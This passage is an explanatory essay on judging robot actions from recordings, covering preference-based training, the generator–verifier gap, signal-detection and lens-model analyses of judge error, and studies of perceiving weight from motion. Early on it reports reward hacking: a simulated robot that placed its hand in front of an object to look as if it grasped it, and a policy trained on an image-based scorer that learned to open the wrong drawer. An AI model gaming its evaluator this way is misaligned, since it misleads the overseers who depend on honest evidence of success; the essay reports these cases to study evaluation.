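# Judging Physical Behavior from Recordings: Missing Information versus Intrinsic Difficulty

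## When is judging a physical action harder than performing it?

People and AI systems often have to judge from a recording whether a physical action went well, for example whether a robot gripped a cup, seated a plug or opened the right drawer. Researchers use these judgments to test robots and, increasingly, to train them. The judgments are often wrong, sometimes because the camera didn't capture the deciding fact and sometimes because the action would be hard to judge even with all the facts.

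In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots by showing people short clips of the robots' behavior and asking which clip looked better. According to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to hold it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for the evaluators to estimate depth. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behavior, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute the illusion to the evaluators' single viewpoint. From one fixed angle, a hand around an object and a hand in front of it can look nearly the same.

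This evidence is thin. The post describes the case in a few lines and an animation, and doesn't report how many evaluators were deceived or the grasp rate before or after the repair. The technical paper on the method doesn't mention the grasping task. But the mechanism is clear enough to reason about.

### Training from human preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train machines on goals that people can recognize but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. Their method runs three processes side by side. A policy, the rule by which the robot turns what it senses into actions, acts in a simulator. From time to time a person receives two clips of one to two seconds each and picks the better one, calls a tie, or declines to compare them. A neural network called the reward predictor then learns to give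 every moment of behavior a score, r̂, that would explain the person's choices. The model behind it is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over clip 2)]

so that a clip whose total score is one point higher wins about 73% of the time. (The researchers also assumed that people answer at random in one case out of ten.) The policy, meanwhile, learns by trial and error to collect as much predicted score as it can. This trial-and-error process is reinforcement learning.

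The method needs little human time. With 700 comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. A scoring formula that OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write in *Learning through human feedback* that a person has to review only around 0.1% of the behavior. But everything the robot learns about its goal comes from what people could make out in that small sample.

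Two details in the paper's appendices suggest that the researchers knew this. The standard versions of the robotics tasks subtract points for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because a human supervisor cannot see torque directly. They also told their raters to judge only events they had seen in the clip, and expected many answers of "can't tell" where a pendulum had left the screen. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which has an AI model review robot actions from images, similarly tells the model never to invent hidden force or mistake closed fingers for a grasp. Such rules help when the judge notices that something is missing, but they would have done little against the grasping illusion, because the evaluators thought they had seen a grasp.

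### The generator–verifier gap

This approach assumes that recognizing a good result is easier than producing one. The difference in difficulty is called the generator–verifier gap. In Sudoku, the stock example used in Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, filling in the grid takes many tries, but checking a finished grid is trivial. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states the assumption explicitly for human oversight of AI: for many tasks worth solving, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behavior that leads to it, where "easier" may mean less labor or fewer insights. If this is true, people can train machines to do what they could not do themselves, but on any task where it is false, a human rater has little to teach and may teach the wrong thing.

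There is decent evidence in some fields for the assumption that judging is easier than performing. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied language models that learn to summarize text. Training the summarizer with a reward model, a network that scores outputs, worked better than fitting it directly to the same preference data, even though the reward model cannot add any information. They favor the explanation that recognizing a good summary is easier to learn than writing one. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the summarizer picked out good summaries about as well as one of equal size. Roboticists rely on the same idea. In *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robot samples several candidate actions, a second network called a verifier scores them, and the robot executes the best. The paper cites an existing theoretical result that,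 with n expert examples, the verifier's error shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the shortfall of a policy that imitates varied experts shrinks only as 1/√n. With a hundred times more data, the verifier's error would fall about a hundredfold and the policy's shortfall about tenfold.

Computational complexity gives only limited support to the general claim that judging is easier than performing. Leike and colleagues cite the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, which can take exponential time with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. But this problem belongs to NP, a class defined by solutions that are quick to check. Outside NP, judging can be harder than performing. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. A defender could reply that an overseer need not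 decide every case and can ask for unclear work to be made clearer. That works when the overseer can tell clear work from unclear, but it would not have caught the hand in front of the object, which looked clear.

The gap is inverted when recognizing a good result is harder than producing one. Wei's essay gives everyday examples: checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) hypothesizes that generative models learn to produce more readily than to understand, whereas the reverse is usually true of humans. This does not always hold. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight language models and found that the models could consistently verify a fact before they could state it.

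Davidson and colleagues sort gaps between the difficulty of performing a task and judging it into factual, computational and aesthetic ones, but physical actions don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Someone judging a robot usually has only a recording of what it did, whereas someone checking a sentence, a proof or a sonnet has the whole work on the page. Leike and colleagues list technical domains, complexity, high dimensionality, delayed effects and unfamiliarity as things that make outcomes hard for people to evaluate. They don't list a blocked view, though it is enough to make judging harder than performing, even for a task that a child could judge with a clear view.

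Tightening a screw until it is snug takes no great skill, because the person can feel the resistance climb when the head meets the wood. Judging the result from video is harder because the viewer can't feel that resistance. If the thread has stripped, the head may sit just as flush and the hand may stop in the same place, so the viewer may never notice a fault that the person holding the screwdriver feels at once. A slowing turn or a strained grip gives the viewer some evidence of force. Still, *Ego2Contact* (2026) treats the location of contact and how forces change over time as essential to reliable manipulation, and observes that video from a person's own viewpoint rarely includes any record of touch. *TacClip* (2026), which presents a clip-on force sensor for bare fingers, similarly warns that when demonstrations for robots are recorded only as pictures and motion data, they can omit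 the forces on which success depends.

### Episodes, channels and criteria

An episode is one recorded attempt at a task, from start to finish. Judges usually evaluate one episode at a time. For example, each item in *FailBench* (2026), a test of AI judges, consists of one robot attempt with its instruction, its images and a label for success or failure. A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that produces the robot's actions. One policy produces many different episodes because objects start in slightly different places and contacts vary between attempts.

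The observation channel is all the information the judge receives about an episode. It may be one video, several views, a force trace or a soundtrack. The evaluators of the grasping robot had a short clip from one angle. The full state is a complete physical description of the episode, including all positions, contacts and forces. Only a simulator can supply it, and only for the simulated world, so nobody has it for a real robot.

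Finally, a judge needs to know the criterion, the standard for what counts as success or better behavior. In the racing game Enduro, the normal criterion is to pass as many cars as possible, but Leike and colleagues describe an agent that learned from human feedback to drive alongside the other cars instead. The same driving would fail by the game's standard but succeed by the one the agent was trained on. Some criteria are too specific to work out by watching the recording. For a simulated arm that reaches toward a red dot, Christiano and colleagues instructed their raters that staying at a middling distance for the whole clip is better than being near for part of it and far for part of it.

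### If the evaluator had seen everything

With the full state, the evaluators of the grasping robot would have had the three-dimensional position of every finger and a list of all contacts. If the hand was only hovering in front of the object, the list would have shown no contact between them, and the evaluators would have needed almost no judgment to reach a verdict. A usable sense of depth, which is only part of that information, was enough for OpenAI to report the problem as addressed.

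The white lines made depth easy to estimate, but the earlier picture may have held either no usable depth information or faint cues that the evaluators overlooked. A poor recording and a poor reading of it can produce the same wrong verdict, so telling them apart requires separating the error due to the recording from the error due to the evaluators.

AI judges make mistakes about things in plain view. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics, gave full marks to an episode whose last frame shows a toy monkey still in the air above the towel. In *CriticHack* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a model that rates robot behavior from images. Robometer could score opening the upper drawer as highly as opening the middle one. Training pushes a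 policy toward whatever its judge scores highly, so wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 percentage points, while real successes rose by 10.2 points. When the researchers trained on the simulator's own record of task completion instead, successes rose and wrong-drawer failures showed no clear change. Access to the simulator's state removed the error even though the images showed which drawer was open, so a fix of this kind does not prove that the images lacked the answer.

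Other questions remain hard to answer even with the full state, such as whether the robot will succeed next time. Luo and colleagues also ran their initial policy, before any training on scores, on a real robot arm, and it opened the correct drawer in 13 of 120 trials (10.8%). A judge who watched one of those 13 episodes, with every force and contact on record, could certify that the drawer opened but would be badly wrong to expect the same result again, because this policy fails about nine times in ten. The details of a success may contain hints, such as a grip that barely held, but even a complete record of one episode does not establish how often the policy succeeds.

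Suppose a robot puts a glass on a shelf twice, once in four seconds with a bang and once in twelve seconds without a sound. Two raters who know the exact timing and peak force of both episodes may still disagree about which is better. A warehouse manager might well prefer the first, and the owner of the glass the second. More sensors would make the measurements more precise but wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the raters lack a shared criterion. Wei's essay lists agreement of this kind ("everyone agrees what good solutions are") first among the conditions that make a task easy to train for, and much physical behavior lacks it.

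A verdict on a recorded action can be wrong or contested because a contact was hidden, the judge overlooked a drawer, the attempt succeeded by luck, or the standard for success was unsettled. The score doesn't distinguish these causes. How much of the error in judging physical behavior would disappear if the judge also had another view, force-sensor readings or a simulator's full state, and how much would remain even with complete information?

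## How can a wrong verdict be traced to the recording, the judge or the question?

If the criterion is fixed first, a judge's error rate over many episodes divides exactly into three parts, due to the question, the recording and the judge.

Suppose a robot tries many times to push a peg into a hole, and the criterion counts the peg as seated if its tip stops within half a millimeter of the bottom. A judge watches a video of each attempt and answers yes or no. E(judge) is the share of episodes that this judge gets wrong. E(channel) is the lowest error rate that any judge, however skilled, could reach from the same videos, and E(state) is the lowest that any judge could reach with the full state of each episode. Then

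E(judge) = E(state) + [E(channel) − E(state)] + [E(judge) − E(channel)]

E(state) and E(channel) cancel in the sum, leaving E(judge). This would be true of any three numbers, but the split is informative because neither bracket can be negative. The judge error, E(judge) − E(channel), can't be negative because nobody can do better than the best possible judge of the same videos. The channel loss, E(channel) − E(state), can't be negative because someone with the full state could work out what the camera would have recorded and judge from that.

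E(state) measures intrinsic difficulty, and it is zero for a fact about the episode because the full state determines the answer. For example, the peg's position determines whether it is seated. A person might still misread a long printout of positions and contacts, but that would be judge error. *Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) gives the general formulas for a judge who knows the exact state, and so can pick the best answer for each state, and for a judge who has no information. Without information, the judge can do no better than always give the more common answer, and errs as often as the rarer outcome occurs. That is half the time at even odds, but only 10% of the time if nine pegs in ten are seated. Channel loss on a question of fact therefore cannot exceed the frequency of the rarer outcome, and a low error rate may mean only that failures were rare.

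Intrinsic difficulty is generally above zero for a claim about the policy, such as "it will seat the next peg", because the full state of one episode doesn't determine what happens in another. Until someone sets the criterion, no answer counts as wrong, so none of the three rates is defined. The choice of criterion also changes the channel loss. A camera that clearly shows a two-millimeter gap may not show a half-millimeter gap, so tightening the tolerance can make an adequate recording inadequate.

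Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty "epistemic" if it comes from the learner's ignorance and "aleatoric" if it comes from chance in the data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) shows that the aleatoric part, often described as irreducible, depends on what the learner observes. In its example, two classes overlap when each case comes with one measurement and separate completely when a second is added. Channel loss creates this sort of uncertainty, which no viewer of the video can remove but another sensor might.

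More footage from the same camera wouldn't help. According to *JUCAL* (2026), collecting more samples doesn't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but measuring more features of each sample does on average. In individual cases, a new feature can increase uncertainty. In the paper's example, an apartment's other features make a sale look almost impossible, but learning that it is a Park Avenue penthouse brings the odds closer to even. A force trace could likewise make a judge less sure about a peg that looked perfectly seated, yet still reduce uncertainty on average over many pegs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a similar case for epistemic uncertainty, some of which remains after any amount of data from the usual source but disappears with one sample from another source.

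### Why enhancing a video adds no evidence

Sharpening a doubtful recording, slowing it down, or running it through a network that estimates depth cannot reduce channel loss. A judge who has the original can always apply the same processing and then decide in the same way, so the best judge of the original does at least as well as the best judge of the enhanced version. Statisticians call this the data processing inequality. Van Rooyen's proof needs little more than the fact that every decision rule available after the processing is also available before it, and that the minimum over a larger set of rules cannot be higher.

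Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, prove the same result and state its condition explicitly. Once the original is known, the processed version must contain no further information about the true answer. A depth network can use what it learned from other scenes, because the best possible judge has that general knowledge too, but it can't use any other information about this episode. If the enhancement software also reads the robot's joint sensors, it adds a new source of information, and the inequality no longer applies to the video alone. The inequality also doesn't apply to the white lines in OpenAI's grasping task, because the researchers added them to the scene itself and not to the finished recording. The best judge can always ignore an additional observation, so, as Xu and Raginsky note, it never raises the lowest achievable loss.

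Under a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1951, one observation is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first, meaning that someone could produce the second by adding noise to the first. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a proof. A blurred video, for example, is a garbled version of the sharp one. When two cameras record a fixture from opposite sides, usually neither recording is a garbled version of the other. Each is then better for some question, so which camera is better depends on what the judge has to decide.

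Processing a recording can reduce error by real judges. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an encrypted message. In the classical theory, it carries the same information as its decryption, because unlimited computing power could recover one from the other, but an ordinary reader can use only the decryption. They therefore define information relative to the prediction methods a particular observer can apply. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, which the data processing inequality rules out for an observer with unlimited computing power. Slow motion may do the same for a person watching a fast insertion, in which case the evidence was already in the recording.

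### Measuring a judge against an ideal observer

An ideal observer is a theoretical judge that makes the best possible use of a given set of observations, so its error rate is E(channel). Psychologists compare people with the ideal observer using a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose a judge reduces each video to one number, the strength of the evidence that the peg is seated. Over many episodes, these numbers form one bell curve for unseated pegs and another, centered higher, for seated pegs. d′ is the distance between the two centers, measured in standard deviations. When d′ = 0, the curves coincide and the judge is guessing.

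If both outcomes are equally likely and the judge favors neither answer, the best cutoff lies midway between the curves, and

proportion correct = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, take this formula from the classic theory of signal detection, along with the usual definition of a person's efficiency:

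efficiency = (d′ human / d′ ideal)²

Squaring d′ converts sensitivity into an amount of evidence, because d′ grows with the square root of the number of independent, equally good observations. A person with an efficiency of 25% does as well as an ideal observer with a quarter of the evidence.

In *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, Abbey and Eckstein (2014) measured people's efficiency, relative to an ideal observer, at detecting a faint bright spot in images of random noise. Five observers each judged 2,000 images in every condition. When they only had to say whether a spot was present at a marked position, average efficiency ranged from 35% to 59%, depending on the texture of the noise. When they had to find a spot that could be anywhere in a search area, it rose to between 63% and 82%. People needed about twice as much contrast for the search, but the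 contrast the ideal observer needed increased by a larger factor. So people may make many errors on a task and still have little room to improve.

The observers were least efficient with white noise, in which neighboring pixels are unrelated. Abbey and Eckstein then filtered these images to make their texture cloudier, closer to that of natural scenes. The three people in this follow-up reached 66% efficiency at the marked position and 80% in the search, compared with 35% and 63% for the whole group without the filter. A filter cannot add evidence about the spot, so the gain came from a reduction in judge error.

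A judge can also introduce error after reading the evidence perfectly. Suppose a video leaves a 70% chance that the peg is seated. Always answering "seated" to such videos is right 70% of the time. According to some theories of perception, people instead match their answers to the odds, answering "seated" in only 70% of such cases. They would then be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Murray and colleagues tested this by showing people the same noisy images twice without telling them. Practiced observers gave the same answer both times more often than matching predicts. This is evidence against matching in experienced judges, but beginners might still do it.

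Solomon (2020), in *Five dichotomies in the psychophysics of ensemble perception*, stresses that efficiency describes performance relative to the available information, not how the judge arrives at an answer. Efficiency may also vary with the difficulty of the material, so a figure obtained from easy clips may not hold for hard ones. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* calculates that a viewer who detects faint signals with 100% efficiency at d′ = 3 would have an efficiency of only 24% at d′ = 1, because human performance falls off faster than the ideal as signals weaken. Tokita, Ueda and Ishiguchi (2016), in *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics*, point out that if a measured efficiency exceeds 100%, the supposed ideal observer is probably the wrong model of the task.

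### The peg, worked through

These numbers are invented for illustration. Half of the pegs are seated, and all judges are unbiased. An ideal observer of the video has d′ = 1 and is right 69% of the time. A person watching the same video has d′ = 0.5 and is right 60% of the time, so the person's efficiency is (0.5/1)² = 25%. An ideal observer who also has a force trace, a record of how hard the peg pushed back at each moment, has d′ = 3 and is right 93% of the time. The last two rows of the table show two ways the person might respond to the force trace.

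| Judge and observations | d′ | Correct | Intrinsic difficulty | Channel loss | Judge error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer, video | 1 | 69% | 0 | 31 points | 0 |
| Person, video | 0.5 | 60% | 0 | 31 points | 9 points |
| Ideal observer, video and force | 3 | 93% | 0 | 7 points | 0 |
| Person, video and force, still 25% efficient | 1.5 | 77% | 0 | 7 points | 16 points |
| Person, video and force, ignores the force | 0.5 | 60% | 0 | 7 points | 33 points |

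Of the person's 40 points of error on video, 31 are channel loss and 9 are judge error, so perfect training in watching videos would remove at most 9 points. Giving the person the force trace would remove 17 points, lowering total error from 40 to 23, even if they used it no more efficiently than the video (25%).

Judge error nevertheless rises from 9 points to 16 in that case, although the person is no less efficient, because there is now more evidence that can go unused. For the person who ignores the force trace, total error stays the same, but 24 points of it are now attributed to the judge instead of the recording. Someone who adds a sensor and sees no improvement therefore can't conclude that the sensor recorded nothing useful.

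Bias needs separate treatment because efficiency computed from d′ doesn't reflect it. Suppose a viewer extracts all the information in the video, with d′ = 1, but sets the cutoff for "seated" one standard deviation too low. This viewer recognizes 93% of the seated pegs but also calls 69% of the unseated ones seated, for an overall accuracy of 62%. Efficiency is still 100%, yet judge error lowers accuracy by 7 points. Telling the viewer to be stricter could remove this error without any new information.

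### The lens model

Many verdicts on physical behavior are ratings on a scale, such as how deep the peg went or how smoothly the arm moved. Psychologists have a method for tracing errors in these ratings without an ideal observer. It comes from Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judgment and the fact being judged are two separate functions of the same imperfect cues. For the depth of a peg, the cues might be the length still showing above the hole, the distance the gripper traveled, and whether it slowed before stopping.

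An analyst fits two weighted sums of these cues. One predicts the true depth as well as possible, and the other predicts the judge's ratings. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the resulting lens model equation:

r_a = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

- r_a, called achievement, is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth.
- Re is the predictability of the truth: how closely the best weighted sum of the cues tracks the real depth.
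- Rs is the judge's consistency: how closely a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judge's own ratings.
- G, called matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two sums. It is high when the judge gives each cue roughly the weight it deserves.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the judge notices something real that the analyst left off the list of cues, or combines the cues in some valid way that a weighted sum can't express.

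A new sensor can raise Re by supplying cues that track the truth more closely, but it doesn't by itself make the judge weigh the cues properly or apply the weights consistently. With G = 0.9, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0, raising Re from 0.6 to 0.9 raises achievement from 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43 to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.65. A perfect judge using the old cues (G = Rs = 1) would reach only 0.60, so the imperfect judge with the better sensor does better, as in the peg example.

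This calculation assumes that G (matching) and Rs (consistency) stay the same when the sensor arrives. Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis gives this assumption some support. It covers 259 task environments from 78 papers published between 1954 and 2006, with almost 320,000 judgments. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80, predictability 0.79 and C 0.05. Across the environments, neither matching nor consistency was correlated with predictability (−0.01 and 0.08), so people used good information about as well as poor information.

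Matching did vary with the number of cues, averaging 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. If the new sensor in the example overloaded the judge and lowered G from 0.9 to 0.71, achievement would reach 0.51 instead of 0.65. G would have to fall to 0.6 before the sensor gave no benefit. However, these averages come from different tasks, and nobody in these studies added a sensor to an existing task.

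Practice with the task also helped. Average achievement was 0.60 where people could learn over several rounds and 0.44 where they couldn't, and the advantage remained after Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for how predictable the tasks were. The lower figure may be the better guide for people who rate recordings and never find out how the peg sat. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, a later meta-analysis of 35 studies, excluded studies with feedback or learning opportunities on the ground that decision makers rarely get such feedback in real life. All these averages are rough. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, fault the earlier meta-analyses for not properly correcting for artifacts of study design.

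Inconsistency alone lowers a judge's achievement. If an analyst replaces a judge with the weighted sum that describes the judge's own ratings, the weights stay the same every time, and the expected achievement is G × Re. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, this averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. The improvement doesn't require a new sensor or a better understanding of the task.

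The equation can't detect a constant bias, because differences in averages don't affect correlations. A judge who rates every peg two millimeters too deep has the same r_a as an otherwise identical judge without that bias. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) point this out in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* and also relate 1 − Re² to what the book *Noise* calls "objective ignorance". That label can mislead for a recording, because Re depends on which cues the analyst listed and on the assumption that a weighted sum is the right way to combine them. If Re is low, the video may lack the answer, or the analyst may have overlooked the part that contains it.

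### When nobody can calculate the ideal observer

Abbey and Eckstein could calculate their ideal observer because they had generated the noise themselves and knew its statistics exactly. Nobody knows the statistics of ordinary video, with its reflections, shadows and half-hidden grippers, that well. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) notes that the best possible classifier can be used only when the probability distributions of the classes are known, which is rare in real problems. An ideal observer is still possible for some narrow questions. *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance* compares people with an ideal observer that judges speed in natural image movies, using 7,000 movies per person. But each movie lasts about a quarter of a second, and the only question is which of two moves faster, which is much narrower than whether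 a peg has reached the bottom of a hole.

The usual substitute is a model trained on recordings whose true outcomes are known. Its error rate on new recordings of the same kind is an upper bound on E(channel), apart from sampling error, since the best possible judge does at least as well. Suppose such a model errs on 34% of the peg videos and a person errs on 40%. Then at most 34 of the person's 40 percentage points of error are channel loss, and at least 6 are judge error. A better model that errs on 32% would tighten these bounds to 32 and 8. If a model succeeds, the recordings contained the answer, at least for episodes of that kind. But a model's failure doesn't show that the answer was missing, because a better model might succeed. Channel ablations, which add or remove observation channels while the episodes stay the same, can narrow the range further.

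Disagreement among raters can overstate the channel loss. The lowest possible error is the average of min(η, 1 − η), where η is the probability, given the recording, that the answer is yes. If a video leaves an 80% chance that the peg is seated, the best answer is "seated", and it is wrong 20% of the time. One might estimate η by the share of raters who say yes. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reports such an estimate for 10,000 small photographs. Each had about 50 human votes on what it showed, which were reduced to whether it was an animal. The estimate was higher than the 0.05% error rate that a trained network had achieved on the same photographs. Since the lowest possible error can't be higher than an achieved error rate, the votes overstated it because much of the uncertainty came from the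 raters rather than the photographs.

The researchers got far more plausible estimates by first calibrating the votes, adjusting them to match how often each level of agreement turned out to be right. Doing this for robot videos would require the true outcomes for a sample of episodes, from a source more reliable than the video. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a judge who answers "50% likely" to every video is perfectly calibrated when half of the pegs are seated. An analyst who trusted those answers would put the lowest possible error at 50%, even if every video clearly showed whether the peg was seated.

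## How much of force and contact can be seen in a video?

Forces change how people and objects move, and a camera records that movement. Someone carrying a heavy suitcase leans away from it, and a stuck drawer jerks when it comes loose. A silent video with no force readings may therefore still show how hard someone pulled or how much a box weighed. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1980s, mostly by asking people to judge how much weight someone else was lifting.

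### Judging weight from points of light

Runeson and Frykholm (1981), in *Visual perception of lifted weight*, videotaped a person lifting and carrying a box so that only 21 bright patches showed, on the person's joints and the corners of the box. For each extra kilogram in the box, the 26 observers' estimates of its weight rose by 0.87 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8 kg. In a second experiment, people's estimates rose by 1.00 kg per kilogram when they watched such lifts live (standard deviation 3.1 kg) and by 1.20 kg when they lifted the boxes themselves (2.0 kg).

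Dividing each slope by its standard deviation gives a rough d′ per kilogram. For two boxes 5 kg apart, d′ is about 1.1 with the patches, 1.6 with live viewing and 3.0 with lifting. If the errors follow a bell curve, an unbiased judge who has to say whether a box is the lighter or heavier of the two would be right about 72% of the time with the patches, 79% with live viewing and 93% with lifting. The patches preserved much of the information in a live view, but lifting the box was far more informative than watching.

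*Visual perception of lifted weight* (2025), a blog post named after the paper, reports that in the pilot studies, observers with an ordinary view mostly said they relied on facial expressions, straining muscles and sounds, and only some mentioned movement. The patches removed all the cues most of them had mentioned, yet the estimates remained good. A rater's own account can therefore be a poor guide to which evidence in a recording matters.

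In 1983 Runeson and Frykholm tested whether lifters could deceive observers about how heavy a box was. According to *Using kinematics to perceive expectations and deception* (2025), another post on the same blog, actors lifted boxes of 6.5, 11.5 and 19 kg, then lifted a 4-kg box while pretending it was as heavy as each of those. The observers, who again saw only patches, detected the pretense more often when the pretended weight was greater. Their estimates of the pretended weight rose as the actors pretended to lift heavier boxes, while their estimates of the real weight were too high but roughly constant.

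In another experiment from the 1983 paper, the actors knew what they were about to pick up, and the clips ended just before the lift. Three observers identified every weight correctly, and two more made one error each. The clips can only have shown what the actors expected about the weight, so an actor with a false belief about it would presumably have misled the same observers.

The observers in 1981 had some help. Before each block of five trials, they saw a lift of middling weight and learned how heavy it was. Bingham (1987), in *Kinematic Form and Scaling*, tested how much this mattered, using a much poorer display. Three lifters did one-arm curls with their backs against a wall and one elbow on a rest, so they couldn't lean to keep their balance. Nine observers judged the lifts first without help, then with a known weight for comparison, and finally with each lifter's maximum as well.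 Actual weight explained 34% to 59% of the variance in their estimates without help, depending on the lifter, and 43% to 62% with all of it. (The order never changed, so practice may account for part of the gain.)

The known weight made the greatest difference for the weakest lifter, a woman whose maximum was 9 kg. It reduced observers' average error for her weights from an overestimate of about 7 kg to almost zero. Their estimates of how hard each lifter was working, as a percentage of that lifter's maximum, hardly changed when they received more information. Observers could see effort in the display, but they needed to know something about the lifter to convert it into kilograms.

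Some evidence of force is visible even in still images. Valenti and Costall (1997), in *Visual Perception of Lifted Weight From Kinematic and Static (Photographic) Displays*, showed people photographs taken from videos of someone lifting and carrying a box. People could distinguish the weights well from photographs of slow, controlled phases, such as walking with the box or setting it on a table, but they needed video to do so for the lift itself. A judge who receives a few frames of an episode may therefore have good evidence or almost none, depending on the frames.

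### Does motion determine the force behind it?

Runeson explained these results with a principle called the kinematic specification of dynamics. Kinematics describes positions, speeds and accelerations, and dynamics adds the masses and forces that cause them. On this view, the causes of a movement constrain it so tightly that its visible pattern uniquely determines them, so a viewer only has to detect the right pattern.

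*Using kinematics to perceive 'invisible' causes* (2025) illustrates the principle with balance. A person who picks up a box must lean back to stay upright, and must lean farther for a heavier box. In a simplified form, if the box has mass m and is a distance d in front of the point over which the person balances, a body of mass M must shift its center of mass back by

x = (m / M) · d

A 60-kg person holding a 20-kg box 30 cm in front of their balance point has to shift their weight back 10 cm to stay upright, but only 2 cm for a 4-kg box. An actor can lift the 4-kg box as slowly as if it weighed 20 kg, but can't lean back as far as the heavier box would require without going off balance. Runeson and Frykholm suggested that these balancing movements let viewers detect the deception. Bingham notes that they also found that slow lifts made boxes look heavy, so the deception partly worked.

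Collisions make a cleaner test because physics supplies the exact answer. When two pucks collide without friction, momentum is conserved, so along the line of the collision

mass of B / mass of A = speed lost by A / speed gained by B

Anyone who can read the speeds off a video can calculate which of two colliding pucks is heavier and by how much. Gilden and Proffitt (1994), in *Heuristic judgment of mass ratio in two-body collisions*, argued that people instead use two rules of thumb, judging an object to be lighter if it bounces back or if it leaves the collision faster. They showed that these rules explained the basic patterns in data that Runeson and a colleague had published the year before.

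The rules are often right, but not always. Suppose puck A hits a resting puck B at 1.0 m/s, after which A continues at 0.1 m/s and B moves off at 0.6 m/s. A lost 0.9 m/s and B gained 0.6 m/s, so B is one and a half times as heavy as A. Neither puck bounced back, and B left faster than A, so the second rule wrongly implies that B is lighter.

In *Support for the cue-heuristic model is based on suboptimal observer performance*, Runeson (1995) replied that the two experiments Gilden and Proffitt relied on were unsuitable for testing theories because they mixed up several factors and varied the collisions too little. In a third experiment from the same paper, Runeson found conditions under which observers used only the speeds along the line of the collision, which are the speeds the physical law requires.

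Runeson's principle implies that a recording loses little of the information needed to judge force and contact, whereas the evidence for rules of thumb concerns the judge's errors. In the puck example, the video contains the full answer, but a viewer who follows the second rule still gets it wrong. So Gilden and Proffitt could be right about how most people judge collisions even if nothing is missing from the display. Their evidence also doesn't establish that people use the wrong law, since a viewer who applied the right law to imprecisely perceived speeds could make similar errors. Accurate judgments don't prove Runeson's principle in general either, because someone who assumes that slow lifts mean heavy objects will do well as long as the same person does all the lifting at a natural pace.

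*The limits of visual mass perception* (2009), by Shim, Hecht and colleagues, reports that observers judged a box's weight well from a display of patches on the box and the person lifting it. With one 61 kg lifter and five boxes from 2.3 to 29.5 kg, their estimates correlated 0.9 with the true weights, with an average error of 4.0 kg. When the researchers erased the lifter and left only the patches on the box, the correlation fell to 0.52. Much of the evidence was in the lifter's body, so a video that shows only the object omits it.

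The researchers then played recordings of the lifts 10% or 20% too fast or too slow. Boxes looked lighter in fast playback and heavier in slow playback, and most observers didn't realize the speed had been altered. Slow motion may therefore bias judgments of force, even though it can help viewers see fast events.

One group watched a lifter of 58 kg, and another group watched a much stronger lifter of 141 kg. Observers gave about the same estimate for a 29.5-kg box lifted by the first as for a 75-kg box lifted by the second. The boxes were about the same fraction of each lifter's body mass (51% and 53%), and the balance formula contains only the ratio of box mass to body mass, m / M. A viewer therefore has to know M to recover m, but these viewers underestimated the heavy lifter's body mass by 66 kg and overestimated the lighter one's by 25 kg.

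It isn't clear how much of this error was channel loss. Shim and colleagues point out that the heavy lifter's large trunk restricted his arm swing, a visible sign of his size that the observers missed. The display therefore contained at least some evidence about M, but without an ideal observer for such videos, nobody can say whether it was enough.

### Evidence that viewers overlook

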